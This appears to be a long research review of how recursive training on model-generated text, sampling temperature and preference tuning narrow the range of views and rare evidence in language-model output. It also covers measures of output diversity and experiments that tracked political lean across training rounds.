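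A rough count gives the same answer. The outside document states the position about once in 1,000 rounds. A view that starts from a single copy in a pool of this size lasts about 30 rounds on average, so the position is present about 3% of the time. The evidence appears in the outside document about once in 333,000 rounds, so it would be present in fewer than one round in 10,000. In this model, the pool never settles permanently on one side of the question, so collapse in the theorem's sense does not occur. But a reader who looked at the pool in a random round would almost certainly find only the majority position.

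Adding more outside text solves the problem, but the amount needed grows in proportion to the view's rarity. With about 500 human documents per round, the position would very rarely be absent under the formula. The evidence is over 300 times rarer than the position, so it would need about 150,000 documents or more per round, a sizeable fraction of a pool of a million.

Jangjoo and colleagues found that a prior can also prevent collapse. A prior is an assumption, built into the training procedure, about which models are plausible. It keeps the output varied by pulling the model towards that assumption, so it can protect a minority view only if someone has built that view into the prior. They note that such methods bring out the biases of the procedure, whereas plain maximum likelihood amplifies the biases of the initial data.

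### Survival in the pool and share of the pool

Accumulating text protects a minority view much more than one outside document does. Suppose the pool keeps its original million documents, and each round adds a million more from a model that has learned the current shares perfectly. The minority position's share still moves by chance, but the movements shrink because each new batch is a smaller part of the growing pool. Their variances add up in proportion to 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, which is the series from the regression proof without its first term. However many rounds follow, the position's expected share stays at 0.1%, with a standard deviation of at most about 0.0025 percentage points. The evidence's expected share stays at 3 documents per million, with a standard deviation of at most about 1.4.

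The change matters most for the evidence. The first synthetic batch still has a 5% chance of omitting it, but the three original documents remain in the pool, so the second model learns from them and its batch may include the evidence again.

This calculation assumes an unbiased model. If the models' output never includes the position, perhaps because of sharpening, the 1,000 documents that state it all survive, but after nine rounds the pool has grown to ten million and their share has fallen from 0.1% to 0.01%. If a fraction *r* of each new pool is fresh human text, and people keep stating the position as often as before, its share cannot fall below about *r* times 0.1%.

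The table shows the position's expected share after nine rounds. In the middle case, each model gives the position half the share it had in the training text.

| Set-up | Model keeps the share | Model halves the share | Model never states the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.1% | 0.0002% | 0 |
| Replacement, with 10% fresh human text in each pool | 0.1% | 0.018% | 0.01% |
| Accumulation of synthetic text on top of the original million | 0.1% | 0.035% | 0.01% |

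After 99 rounds, the two right-hand figures for accumulation would be 0.011% and 0.001%, and both would keep falling. With 10% fresh human text, they would still be 0.018% and 0.01%. An archive of old documents preserves a view for as long as the archive exists, but the view's share stays stable only if people keep writing or developers give old text extra weight.

Accumulation therefore guarantees that a minority view stays in the pool, but not that it keeps its share, and a model's output depends on shares. After nine rounds in which no generated text expressed the view, a model that had learned the pool perfectly would take the minority position in one document out of 10,000, compared with one in 1,000 at the start. Whether anyone could still find the surviving documents and restore the view is a separate question about archives.

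A developer may also be unable to train on everything. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest it may be more realistic to assume that data accumulate but each model trains on only a sample. Average error seems to stabilise in this case too, though they knew of no proof. If the pool holds ten million documents, only the three originals contain the evidence, and the developer picks a million documents at random, there is a 73% chance that the next model will train on none of the three. With the same sample size and a pool of 100 million, the chance is 97%. A later sample may include the originals, so the loss is reversible, but most models would train without the evidence even though nobody had deleted it.

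The difference between general variety and particular content also matters in experiments with fresh human text. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) reports an experiment that put a language model through 50 rounds of training. With only synthetic data, the proportion of distinct word sequences in the output fell nearly to zero. With 10% real data in each round, diversity was largely preserved and perplexity on test data kept improving. This is good evidence that a modest supply of human text keeps a language model working. But the proportion of distinct sequences can stay high even when particular sequences are lost, because new ones can replace them.

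Zhang and colleagues tracked particular content, but only in images. Each round of training included a fixed quota of fresh real images, so a rare category could recover after a round in which its share fell. They therefore forecast the risk that a category would fall below a set fraction of its original share, rather than the risk that it would disappear. The most typical images of bags still became rarer despite the fresh images.

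### The cost of not knowing which text is human

Fresh human text is less useful if nobody can tell it apart from generated text. Kanabar and Gastpar (2025), in *Model non-collapse*, measured this effect for discrete distributions, which assign a probability to each of a set of separate items. Such distributions describe a pool of documents that state one view or another better than regression does. In each round, every new sample is real with some probability α and otherwise comes from the previous estimate. All samples stay in the pool, with no labels to show which are real. Kanabar and Gastpar compared the lowest error any method could achieve without labels to the lowest error possible with them.

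If α stays above some fixed level, the missing labels increase the error by at most a constant factor, and they conclude that this avoids collapse in every accepted sense of the term. If α falls towards zero, that factor can grow without limit, even though the estimates still approach the truth. This is because, without labels, a batch of *n* samples, *n*α of them real, is roughly as informative as *n*α² real samples. A batch of a million documents, 10,000 (1%) of them human, would be about as informative as 100 human documents.

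In one example, the amount of human text per round grows in proportion to the number of rounds, *t*, while synthetic text grows with *t*². If samples are labeled as human or synthetic, the error shrinks as 1/*t*². Without labels, it shrinks only as 1/*t*, so by round 100 it is on the order of 100 times larger than with them. No training method removes this gap, though outside information about which samples are real could. Even for a fixed α, the "constant factor" may approach 100 when 1% of the text is human.

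Kanabar and Gastpar caution that their results do not apply directly to practical systems, partly because the proofs need very large samples. The direction of the effect still indicates what an archive can protect. Schaeffer and colleagues note that leading laboratories have already collected human text from the period when it dominated the internet. A developer with such a collection knows that nearly all of it is human and can weight it accordingly. The harm from missing labels falls on text people have written since then, including any new evidence for a minority view.

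## The case that models narrow views before any recursion

Archiving human text keeps rare views in the training pool, but their share of the pool still depends on what each new model writes. Supporters of this position attribute most of the loss to sharpening, in which a model produces common views more often than they appear in its training text. Sharpening can occur in a single model trained only on human text. On this account, recursion only repeats a loss that the first model already caused.

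Some of the sharpening comes from how a program picks words from a trained model, usually at a low temperature and with the least likely words excluded. The rest comes from the tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

### Low temperature and discarded words

Sampling at temperature τ raises the odds between any two candidate words to the power 1/τ. At a temperature of 0.8 the power is 1.25, so a word that was 1,000 times as likely as another becomes about 5,600 times as likely, though the rarer word can still be chosen.

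Other common sampling settings can rule out unlikely words entirely. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely next words. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In the toy model that gave "all" 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08, top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps the first three words and drops "that", so "that" will never appear at this point however many documents the model writes.

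Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, worked out how both kinds of setting affect data with a long tail. They assume that the item at rank *i* has a probability proportional to *i*^(−β), as word frequencies roughly do. A cut-off removes everything beyond some rank *k*. A low temperature τ keeps the whole tail but thins it by changing the exponent from β to β/τ. (The paper prints the condition as τ above 1, which looks like a slip for below 1.) With β at 1.5, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 reduces the thousandth item's probability relative to the first's from about 1/32,000 to about 1/420,000.

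They then asked how well a second model could learn from the shortened data. For a simple learner that can answer only about items it has seen, and with β at 1.5, the error on real data is roughly proportional to

*T*^(−1/3) + *k*^(−1/2)

where *T* is the number of synthetic samples. More samples shrink the first term but leave the second untouched. If the cut-off falls at rank 1,000, extra synthetic text stops helping after something like 32,000 samples, because none of it mentions the missing items. This is an important difference from drift, which larger samples weaken.

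Real data can repair the damage, but slowly. If 2% of the training set comes from the original distribution, the error starts to fall again only at around 1.6 million samples. Dohmatob and colleagues also considered adding data from the tail alone. This restores normal learning only if the added data starts almost exactly where the cut-off fell. If it starts with still rarer items, the ones in between remain missing. They also had Llama 2 continue Wikipedia passages at a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.9. A second generation of text was markedly less useful for training than the first, and mixing in 2% of the original passages helped a great deal. These tests measured average error, so they don't show which content was recovered.

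A rare view can be expressed entirely in common words, as in "The majority is wrong about this," so no cut-off on single words excludes it. An explanation of why whole opinions might fade also has to consider tuning.

### Tuning on human preferences

A base model is a model trained only to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually first train it on examples of good answers. They then ask people to compare two answers to the same request, and adjust the model to produce more answers of the kind these raters prefer.

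Raters prefer familiar answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises evidence that they favour answers that already had a high probability under the base model, even over equally correct alternatives. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this bias, because the raters share it.

The standard form of preference tuning turns such a bias into sharpening. It maximizes average reward minus a penalty of *b* times the model's divergence from the base model. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its base probability multiplied by exp(reward/*b*). Suppose that, among equally correct answers, the reward includes a familiarity bonus of *a* times the logarithm of the base probability. The new probability is then proportional to the base probability raised to the power 1 + *a*/*b*. If *a* is a quarter of *b*, the power is 1.25, the same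 as for a temperature of 0.8. Unlike a temperature setting, however, tuning applies the power to whole answers, and the effect remains when a user samples at a temperature of 1.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested the effect of tuning on tasks where the correct distribution of answers was known. For example, they might ask a model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, call it 200 times, and compare the results with the target using total variation distance, where 0 is a perfect match. For OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released every stage, the average distance rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after preference tuning, and 0.442 after a last stage that rewards verifiably correct answers.

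Further training on ordinary text did not have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens, mostly code, had a distance of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the version tuned as an assistant. Preference tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the distance had already grown in OLMo-2 before that stage began, and a Mistral model whose public description mentions no such stage also got worse. The base models also sampled imperfectly. All these comparisons involve small models, because developers rarely release the base versions of their largest ones.

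### Three rounds instead of thousands

Suppose sharpening raises the odds between views to the power 1.25 in the pool of one million documents. The minority position starts at 1,000 documents, or odds of 1 to 999. Its expected number of documents falls to 178 after one round of full replacement, 21 after two and 1 after three. After a fourth round the expected number would be 0.05, so about 19 pools in 20 would contain no documents with the minority position.

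Drift alone would typically raise or lower the count by about 32 documents per round, and would take about 2,900 rounds to eliminate the position in half of all series. The table applies the same power to other content and to a pool that keeps its earlier text. It leaves out drift, which does not change expected counts.

| Content (documents per million) | Set-up | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
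|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Replacement | 3 | 0.12 | 0.002 | practically 0 |
| Minority position | Replacement | 1,000 | 178 | 21 | 1 |
| Minority position | Accumulation | 1,000 | 589 | 423 | 333 |
| View held by 40% | Replacement | 400,000 | 376,000 | 347,000 | 312,000 |

The last row shows that sharpening also threatens views outside the tail. Drift would barely affect a view with 400,000 documents, but sharpening would reduce it to about 22,000 after ten rounds. Accumulation slows the decline but doesn't stop it. After nine rounds, the position would have 1,505 documents in a pool of ten million, or about 150 per million.

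Riis discusses the extreme case, in which a model always picks the most likely next word instead of sampling, which would preserve the distribution it learned. If a single word determined which side a text took, even a view held by 49% would disappear in one round.

The table simplifies by applying temperature to whole views, whereas models apply it to each word. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that lowering the temperature word by word gives a different result from raising the probabilities of whole texts to a power. The second method lowers the probability of an opening that could continue in many ways, because each of the resulting texts is individually unlikely. Word-by-word sampling lacks this effect because it adjusts each word's probability without regard to what could follow. In a two-word example in *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), answers whose first word has many possible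 continuations have a total probability of 0.308 at a temperature of 0.5, but only 0.213 when the equivalent power, 2, is applied to complete answers.

The difference can even reverse the effect. Suppose a document reaches the minority position only if the model makes twenty particular choices in a row, each with a probability of about 0.708, for a combined probability of 0.001. Each choice is the more likely option at its step, so a temperature of 0.8 raises its probability to about 0.752, and the position's share rises from 1,000 per million to about 3,300. A low temperature could therefore make an unusual conclusion more common when each step toward it is likely. If one early word determines the position instead, the share falls to 178 per million.

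Sharpening from tuning fits the calculation better because it acts on complete answers. It gives exactly 178 if documents on both sides vary equally in wording. The minority would lose more if its wording were more varied than the majority's, and less if it always used the same few phrases.

### Opinions in the output of single models

None of this shows how strongly real models sharpen opinions. Jang and colleagues put 100 questions from American opinion surveys to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, at a temperature of 1. Each prompt described an invented respondent by race, sex, age, education, income and party. For 57 of 100 combinations of respondent and question, the model gave the same answer all 50 times it was asked. Each description fits many people who disagree with one another, so the answers should have varied more than one person's would. Averaged over 100 such respondents per question,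 the answers were at a distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. Choosing respondents to match the actual survey sample made no significant difference.

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. In 56.8% of the 28,763 question-country pairs, no answer had more than 60% support. In those cases the model put too much probability on one option when asked directly how people in that country would respond. The decoding settings exaggerate this result. Answers were read at a temperature of 0.1, which raises odds to the tenth power, so a model that had learned a 60–40 split perfectly would produce about 98–2. The output is still narrower than the survey responses, but much of the narrowing may come from the temperature setting rather than the model.

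Multiple-choice answers also reveal little about arguments. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, compared reviews of 100 books by readers and by five models. They grouped sentences into topics, then grouped each book's reviews into five perspectives by the mix of topics each review covered. Human reviews left out of the grouping covered 97.6% of the perspectives on average, while the models covered between 28.5% and 43.4%, often only one or two of the five. Lack of exposure is an unlikely explanation, because Majer and colleagues estimate that a web collection used to train one of the model families contained about 150,000 reviews from Goodreads, where the human reviews appeared. Some of the gap could reflect the form of the reviews, however, since people write reviews of very different lengths and the method relies on topic counts.

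Comparing base and tuned models can show which ideas become less common after tuning. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asked eight families of open models for the best solution to climate change, using 64 wordings and collecting 50 answers to each. They sorted the proposals into 48 topics. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high for large tuned models as for small base models. At that ratio, if a small base model mentioned it in 10% of answers, a large tuned model would mention it in 83%. Alternative economic systems, social and political approaches and nuclear power all became less common. On poverty and homelessness, tuning made models propose retraining and universal basic income more often, and pension reform and changes to the rules for landlords less often.

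Tuning seems to favour some ideas for reasons other than how common they are, so these shifts don't look like pure sharpening. Universal basic income is hardly the conventional answer to poverty, and several commercial models mentioned nuclear power much more often than the open ones did. The prompts also asked for the "best" or "most promising" concrete solution, often in one sentence, which encourages short technical answers. But base and tuned models received the same prompts at the same settings, so the difference between them comes from the models.

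Models can underrepresent minority opinions even when summarizing text that contains them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarizing 1,000 written opinions about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI changes people's lives. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. Scores were lower for opinions from people who thought most Americans disagreed with them, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

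The same team used software to find opinions with unusual reasoning, such as support for tariffs on the grounds that they restart conversations about race. These opinions scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI, compared with a gap of 0.001 to 0.002 for randomly chosen opinions. Of the people in at least one of these two minority groups, fewer than 10% were in both, so a summary can cover a minority position and still omit an unusual argument for a popular one. The gaps are small, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters. Even a proportionate summary would give rare opinions less space, so a lower score alone doesn't prove sharpening.

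Some models err in the opposite direction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that output can be more varied than the human data it should match, depending on the model and the dataset. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares trained networks with pure drift and finds that some of them smooth their data, giving probability to items absent from their training data. These networks lose variety more slowly than drift predicts, but they also retain spurious items. The power of 1.25 is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for models in general.

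### When a narrower answer is a better one

Peter and colleagues accept that tuning should make answers more accurate, less toxic and closer to the user's request, and that each of these changes reduces variety. For example, a reader who asks for the boiling point of water doesn't need every figure on the web. Tuning models for maximum diversity would bring back harmful content, and some of the excluded views may deserve exclusion.

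Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, suggest judging a model against the distribution it ought to match for a given task. If a question has one correct answer, the model should put all the probability on that answer, but for a survey question the probabilities should match the distribution of respondents' answers. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that tuning improves predictions of opinion where people agree and worsens them where people disagree, which would make narrowing helpful in the first case and harmful in the second.

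This works less well for the questions where minority views matter most. On a disputed empirical question, the share of documents or respondents supporting a view doesn't measure whether it is true. Sharpening, like drift, affects a mistake and an equally rare correct result in the same way. A developer with an independent check on correctness could tell them apart, but many disputed questions have no such check. Peter and colleagues leave open who should decide which views are valuable enough to keep.

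Giving each person the most useful answer can also narrow the range of views across many answers. If people divide 60–40 on a question, a model that always gives the majority answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while one that gives each answer in proportion to its support agrees only 52% of the time. Anyone who scores answers one at a time will prefer the first model, even though all its answers express the same view. Jang and colleagues similarly argue that rewarding single answers in training favours repeating the best one, and they propose scoring groups of answers instead.

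### How much of the range prompting restores

If a model has learned rare views but doesn't state them, a better prompt might bring them out. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to estimate how the whole population would divide on each survey question, instead of answering as one person after another, the distance from the real results fell from 0.46 to 0.22. This is good evidence that tuning hides much of the range of views without erasing it. But percentages don't include the arguments or evidence for a view, and the estimate can only reflect what the model learned.

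Varying the order of the options and the wording of the question between calls reduced the distance to 0.36 while still producing individual answers. Raising the temperature did much less. In some of the artificial tasks, the model preferred one answer so strongly that restoring a 70–30 split would have required a temperature near 17, but the service allows no more than 2. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that higher temperatures add more incoherence than novelty, and that no adjustment at the time of use closes the gap that tuning creates.

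More elaborate prompting helps somewhat. Wu, Chen and colleagues had models generate several perspectives within each demographic group and averaged the answers. Their estimates were 8.4% to 26.4% closer to the survey results than those of an earlier method designed to represent several communities. Peter and colleagues found that asking commercial models to brainstorm first about climate change brought back a few of the missing topics, but mentions of alternative economic systems remained close to zero. A model specialised in climate questions covered a range of topics closer to that of the base models.

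The book reviews suggest that such gains can be shallow. When Majer and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 a different invented personality for each review, its coverage of topics rose from 71.8% to 97.9%, but its coverage of perspectives rose only from 28.5% to 33.8%. The model mentioned nearly every topic that readers mention, but rarely combined and weighted them as different readers do.

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) used 193 questions from the World Values Survey to compare a small model prompted to play members of ten social groups with versions of a model fine-tuned on Reddit posts from those groups. Both methods could bring answers to individual questions closer to the human results, fine-tuning more so, but neither reproduced the correlations between answers, such as a link between valuing family and respecting authority. A prompt can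 therefore restore a minority view's share of the answers to one question without restoring the other beliefs that usually accompany it.

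## Whether a minority view behaves like a statistical rarity

The example assumes that 0.1% of the one million documents state the minority position. Outside the example, "minority" usually refers to how many people hold a view, while the tail of a distribution consists of rare text. Drift and sharpening affect a view only through the documents that state it, and a view held by few people can appear in many documents, while a widely held one can appear in hardly any.

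### From people to documents

If people write in proportion to their numbers, a view held by 10% of them would account for 100,000 documents in a pool of one million. Under full replacement, drift would typically change that count by about 300 per round, so chance poses no realistic threat to the view, which is not in the tail. Sharpening could still erode it, as it would a view held by 40%, but that has little to do with the claim that rare content disappears first.

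However, groups do not write in proportion to their size. Pew Research Center (2019) found that 6% of American adults with public Twitter accounts wrote 73% of the tweets from American adults that mentioned national politics. Per person, they wrote about 42 times as many of these tweets as the other 94%. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, says later research has frequently found the same concentration. The prolific group can also be the smaller side of a dispute. In the Twitter data of *Partisan Asymmetries in Online Political Activity* (2012), right-leaning users were fewer but produced 54% more political content, although the sample included only people who had used at least one political hashtag. A small, committed group can therefore write enough to keep its view well out of the tail.

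Other minorities write less than their numbers would suggest. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, surveyed members of twelve political communities on Reddit and received 439 responses about contentious topics. Participants who thought most members disagreed with them stayed silent 72.1% of the time and were half as likely to post as those who thought they were in the majority. If 10% of people held a view and posted half as often as everyone else, their view would get 5.3% of the posts. The spiral of silence theory predicts a further decline, because readers then see less support for the view and more of its holders fall silent.

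This loss happens before any model is involved, and a model that learned its training text perfectly would still reproduce it. People who do post may also misstate their view. *Silence and Noise* (2026) reports that even people willing to share an opinion online expressed it more or less strongly than they held it in private, and that the gap was larger when they perceived less support.

### Rare in the pool, common in a conversation

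A view's share also depends on which documents are counted. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the open training sets of three model families and used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the main training set of OLMo 3, they classified 3.84% of the sampled documents as left-leaning and 2.17% as right-leaning. Both sides of mainstream politics are therefore small minorities of the whole sample, but right-leaning documents make up 36% of those that lean either way. The exact split is uncertain because the classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in a test on news articles.

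The larger figure is a better guide to what a model will write about politics, since a political prompt already excludes recipes and product reviews. The smaller figure matters for drift, but 2.17% of a million documents is 21,700, far too many for drift to eliminate.

A view that is common in one community can also be missing from a model's answers to general questions. Suppose a forum contributes 600 documents to the pool, and 500 of them take a position that appears nowhere else. The forum's members would not recognise the position as a minority view, since it makes up 83% of the forum's text, but it makes up only 0.05% of the pool's. A prompt in the forum's vocabulary might readily bring it up, while a general question on the subject would almost never do so.

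### Restatement and generalisation

Opponents also keep a view in circulation. If 5,000 of the majority's documents in the example described the minority position before arguing against it, the position would appear in 6,000 documents instead of 1,000.

Documents that rebut a minority view might pass on some belief in it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports fine-tuning models on synthetic documents that asserted false claims. Some of the documents carried a clear label saying that the content was false. The models could easily identify the labelled documents as false when asked, yet training on them still increased belief in the claims. The labels made much difference only for egregious falsehoods. This is only weak evidence about rebuttals, because the labelled documents asserted the claim throughout and merely carried a warning, whereas a rebuttal gives reasons against the claim.

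Another limitation of the drift calculation is that it treats a document as an item a model can only copy, whereas real models assemble sentences from parts. A model that has often read that a tariff raised prices, and has learned how negation works, can write that the tariff did not raise prices without ever having seen that sentence. A view that can be stated briefly can therefore reappear even after its count in the pool falls to zero.

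This helps much less with evidence. A model that was not trained on a certain three-digit measurement might produce the right number about once in 1,000 tries, but it would produce each of the 999 wrong numbers just as often.

### When a few documents carry the evidence

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, across languages, how often a specific fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it.

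Keeping the relevant documents in the training pool may not be enough for a model to learn from them. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and trained small models on the result. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on a mix with 320,000 biographies, memorised almost nothing when they made up 25% or less of the text. It improved steadily only above 30%. Much longer training barely helped. At 20%, accuracy was still near zero after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

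Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. Training favours whatever lowers the average loss most. At 20%, each biography made up less than a millionth of the text, so storing it lowered the loss less than learning a little more about ordinary prose. When they kept only a random subset of the biographies, so each appeared more often, the models memorised more biographies in total. A minority view spread over many findings could therefore be learned less well than one that keeps repeating a few. The threshold falls as models grow, so these percentages do not apply to current large models.

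Large models seem to store most of what they read about well-documented subjects but have trouble retrieving it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without first reasoning in writing. Storage differed by only a few percentage points between popular and obscure facts, while recall often differed by more than 25 points. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

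The direction of the question also mattered. A model might correctly say where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail to say which famous band played its first gig at that club. Similarly, a model might describe a little-known study when a user names it but omit it when asked for evidence supporting the minority position. In recursive training, that omission has the same effect on the next training pool as not knowing about the study, because only what the model writes enters the pool. A finding that only three documents report is probably harder to store and recall than a Wikipedia fact, since many Wikipedia facts also appear on other websites and developers tend to favour Wikipedia when choosing training text.

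### The category and its core

In the clothing-picture experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the reference data were 80% T-shirts and tops and 20% bags. Each round's training set combined 72 fresh real images with 56 noisy ones from the previous generator. After six rounds, more than a fifth of the generated images still counted as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The most typical bags, which the paper calls the core of the category, were the half of real bags that a classifier scored as most bag-like.

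Among the generated images that went back into training, the noise raised the proportion labelled as bags by an average of 2.3 percentage points per round and lowered the proportion in the core by 3.7 points. Bags increased because distorted clothes were labelled as such. Without added noise, the proportion in the core still fell, but only to 82%.

A position's name could survive in text as a caricature while its best arguments disappear. Documents that mention the position to dismiss it, or defend it with a stock argument, would correspond to the distorted clothes. Careful defences that models no longer write would correspond to the shrinking core. The number of documents naming the position could then hold steady or even rise. Majer and colleagues' book reviews suggest something similar within a single generation, since models given invented personalities mentioned nearly every topic that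 readers raised but reproduced only about a third of their perspectives.

The analogy is imperfect. The experimenters added the noise themselves, and in text some habit of the models would have to produce the same effect. Zhang and colleagues' core also consisted of the most typical bags, but the best argument for a position may be unusual even among its defenders. That argument would then be in the tail of an already small category, and more vulnerable than the bags were.

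### Four ways to measure what survives

To test for this kind of loss, researchers need a measure that can detect when a text still names a position but an argument for it has disappeared. The table compares four common approaches.

| Measure | What it counts | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Word diversity | Different words or word sequences | The loss of a position whose vocabulary its opponents share |
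| Embedding distance | How far apart texts lie when software represents them as lists of numbers | A change of side on the same topic |
| Distinct factual claims | Separate statements, weighted by frequency | The loss of very rare claims, and of the reasoning that connects claims |
| Valid alternative answers | Items on a reference list that appear in the output | Anything missing from the list |

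Word diversity is the easiest measure to compute and the least informative here. Rios-Sialer points out that a model can use a broad vocabulary to convey essentially one meaning. Essays for and against a tariff also use mostly the same words, so losing one side may not reduce the vocabulary much.

Embeddings are lists of numbers meant to capture the meaning of texts. Texts about similar things get similar embeddings, but *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that this similarity depends mainly on topic and does not reflect negation. *High-Level Text Preprocessing for Semantic Similarity Analysis of Discursive Texts* (2026) gives the example of a sentence asserting that virtue ethics emphasises rules and another denying it. The two get similar embeddings because they share their content words.

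*Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) measured how often embedding models retrieve arguments for the wrong side of a claim. With the best of three models, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but the wrong side. Choosing sides at random would give about 50% if both sides had equally many arguments. Further training cut the error to 2% on similar data, but on another dataset it more than doubled the number of retrieved arguments that were on the requested side of the wrong topic.

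Ordinary embeddings contain some information about stance. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) found that about 20 directions within them were enough to recover people's preferences in deliberation data, but plain distance mixes those directions with everything else. Even a measure that correctly identifies which side a text takes may miss the substitution of one argument for another, since current methods often confuse similar arguments with similar language, according to *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026). That paper's alternative compares premises and the consequences of conclusions, which would detect the substitution if someone first put both arguments into logical form.

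Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, count claims instead. A model splits each response into separate claims, and a second program groups claims that imply each other. A statement and its denial therefore belong in different groups, which is a clear advantage over embedding distance. The score is the Hill–Shannon diversity, which ecologists use for species:

exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

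Here *p* is each group's share of all the claims. Two equally common claims score 2. If the majority position has 99.9% and the minority position 0.1%, the score is 1.008, and losing the minority position entirely lowers it to 1. That 0.8% drop would be easy to overlook, and a new variation on the majority's claims could more than offset it. To compare models fairly, Wright and colleagues also shrink the samples until they all cover their distributions equally well, which tends to remove claims that appeared only once. Splitting an argument into claims also discards the links between its steps, so the score could stay the same even if a model stopped drawing the conclusion from the premises.

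In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) count how many answers from a list of valid ones a model gives. Asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes, models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians have at least 200. Asked to write about a famous physicist, they named about 6% of those on the corresponding Wikipedia list, most often Einstein. Kirsten and colleagues distinguish accessible diversity, which ordinary prompts produce, from latent diversity, which appears when a user keeps asking for new answers. Accessible diversity was sometimes as little as 1% of latent diversity, so a researcher who used only ordinary prompts could conclude that a model had lost a view it had merely not stated.

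They also distinguish the diversity of knowledge from the representation of groups. If three groups each know several things, a model that repeats one item from each group represents them all but omits most of what they know. Similarly, a minority could have its proper share of the output even if the model gave the same familiar argument for its view every time.

The weakness of this measure is its list of valid answers. Wikipedia is unlikely to include answers that only a handful of documents support, and someone outside the model has to judge which answers are valid. Mathematicians can judge a proof, but on a disputed question people disagree about which answers are valid, and a judge who shares the majority's view may remove the minority position before the count begins. Researchers could instead compile the list from the human documents, with separate entries for the position, each argument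 and each piece of evidence, without judging whether each entry is valid. They would have to do this before the first round of training and find the three documents among the million.

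## Recursive training experiments that tracked opinions and social groups

Most experiments on recursive training measure perplexity or the variety of words, which cannot show which views survive. A few have instead tracked the political lean of the output, how a model treats men and women in the same profession, or a belief that the experimenters planted in the first model. Several of these found that the output moved towards what the base model already tended to write. This shift can work against a view that is common in the training text or favour a rare one.

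### Senators' tweets over 20 rounds

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, used about 95,000 tweets that US senators posted in 2021. They divided the tweets into left-wing and right-wing groups and built five starting sets, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tweets from the left. Each chain of training rounds began with a base model fine-tuned on 8,000 human tweets. In every later round, they fine-tuned a fresh base model of 1 to 2 billion parameters on 4,000 tweets from a growing pool, then added its output and new human tweets to the pool. They ran each chain five times, for 20 rounds each time.

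A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored samples of 250 generated tweets on a scale from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right). Over the rounds, strongly left and strongly right tweets became rarer and neutral ones more common, while moderate tweets on both sides kept their shares. Non-political tweets increased only slightly, so the models were still writing about politics.

The average lean moved towards the centre when the starting set was strongly left or strongly right. A moderately left-wing set ended up further left, and a moderately right-wing set ended up on the left. These results would all follow if the models drifted towards a single point somewhat left of centre. Kovač and colleagues suggest two tendencies, one towards neutral text and one towards the left, and the leftward one was clearer when they excluded neutral tweets. Chains that used only one of the four base models gave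 similar results, though Falcon3 moved a little further left than the others and Llama a little less far.

Drift cannot explain this pattern because it has no preferred direction. Sharpening might explain why strong tweets declined, if they were less common than moderate ones, but it would have pushed a moderately right-wing set further right. The more likely cause is the base models' biases, which each fresh model reintroduced into the chain.

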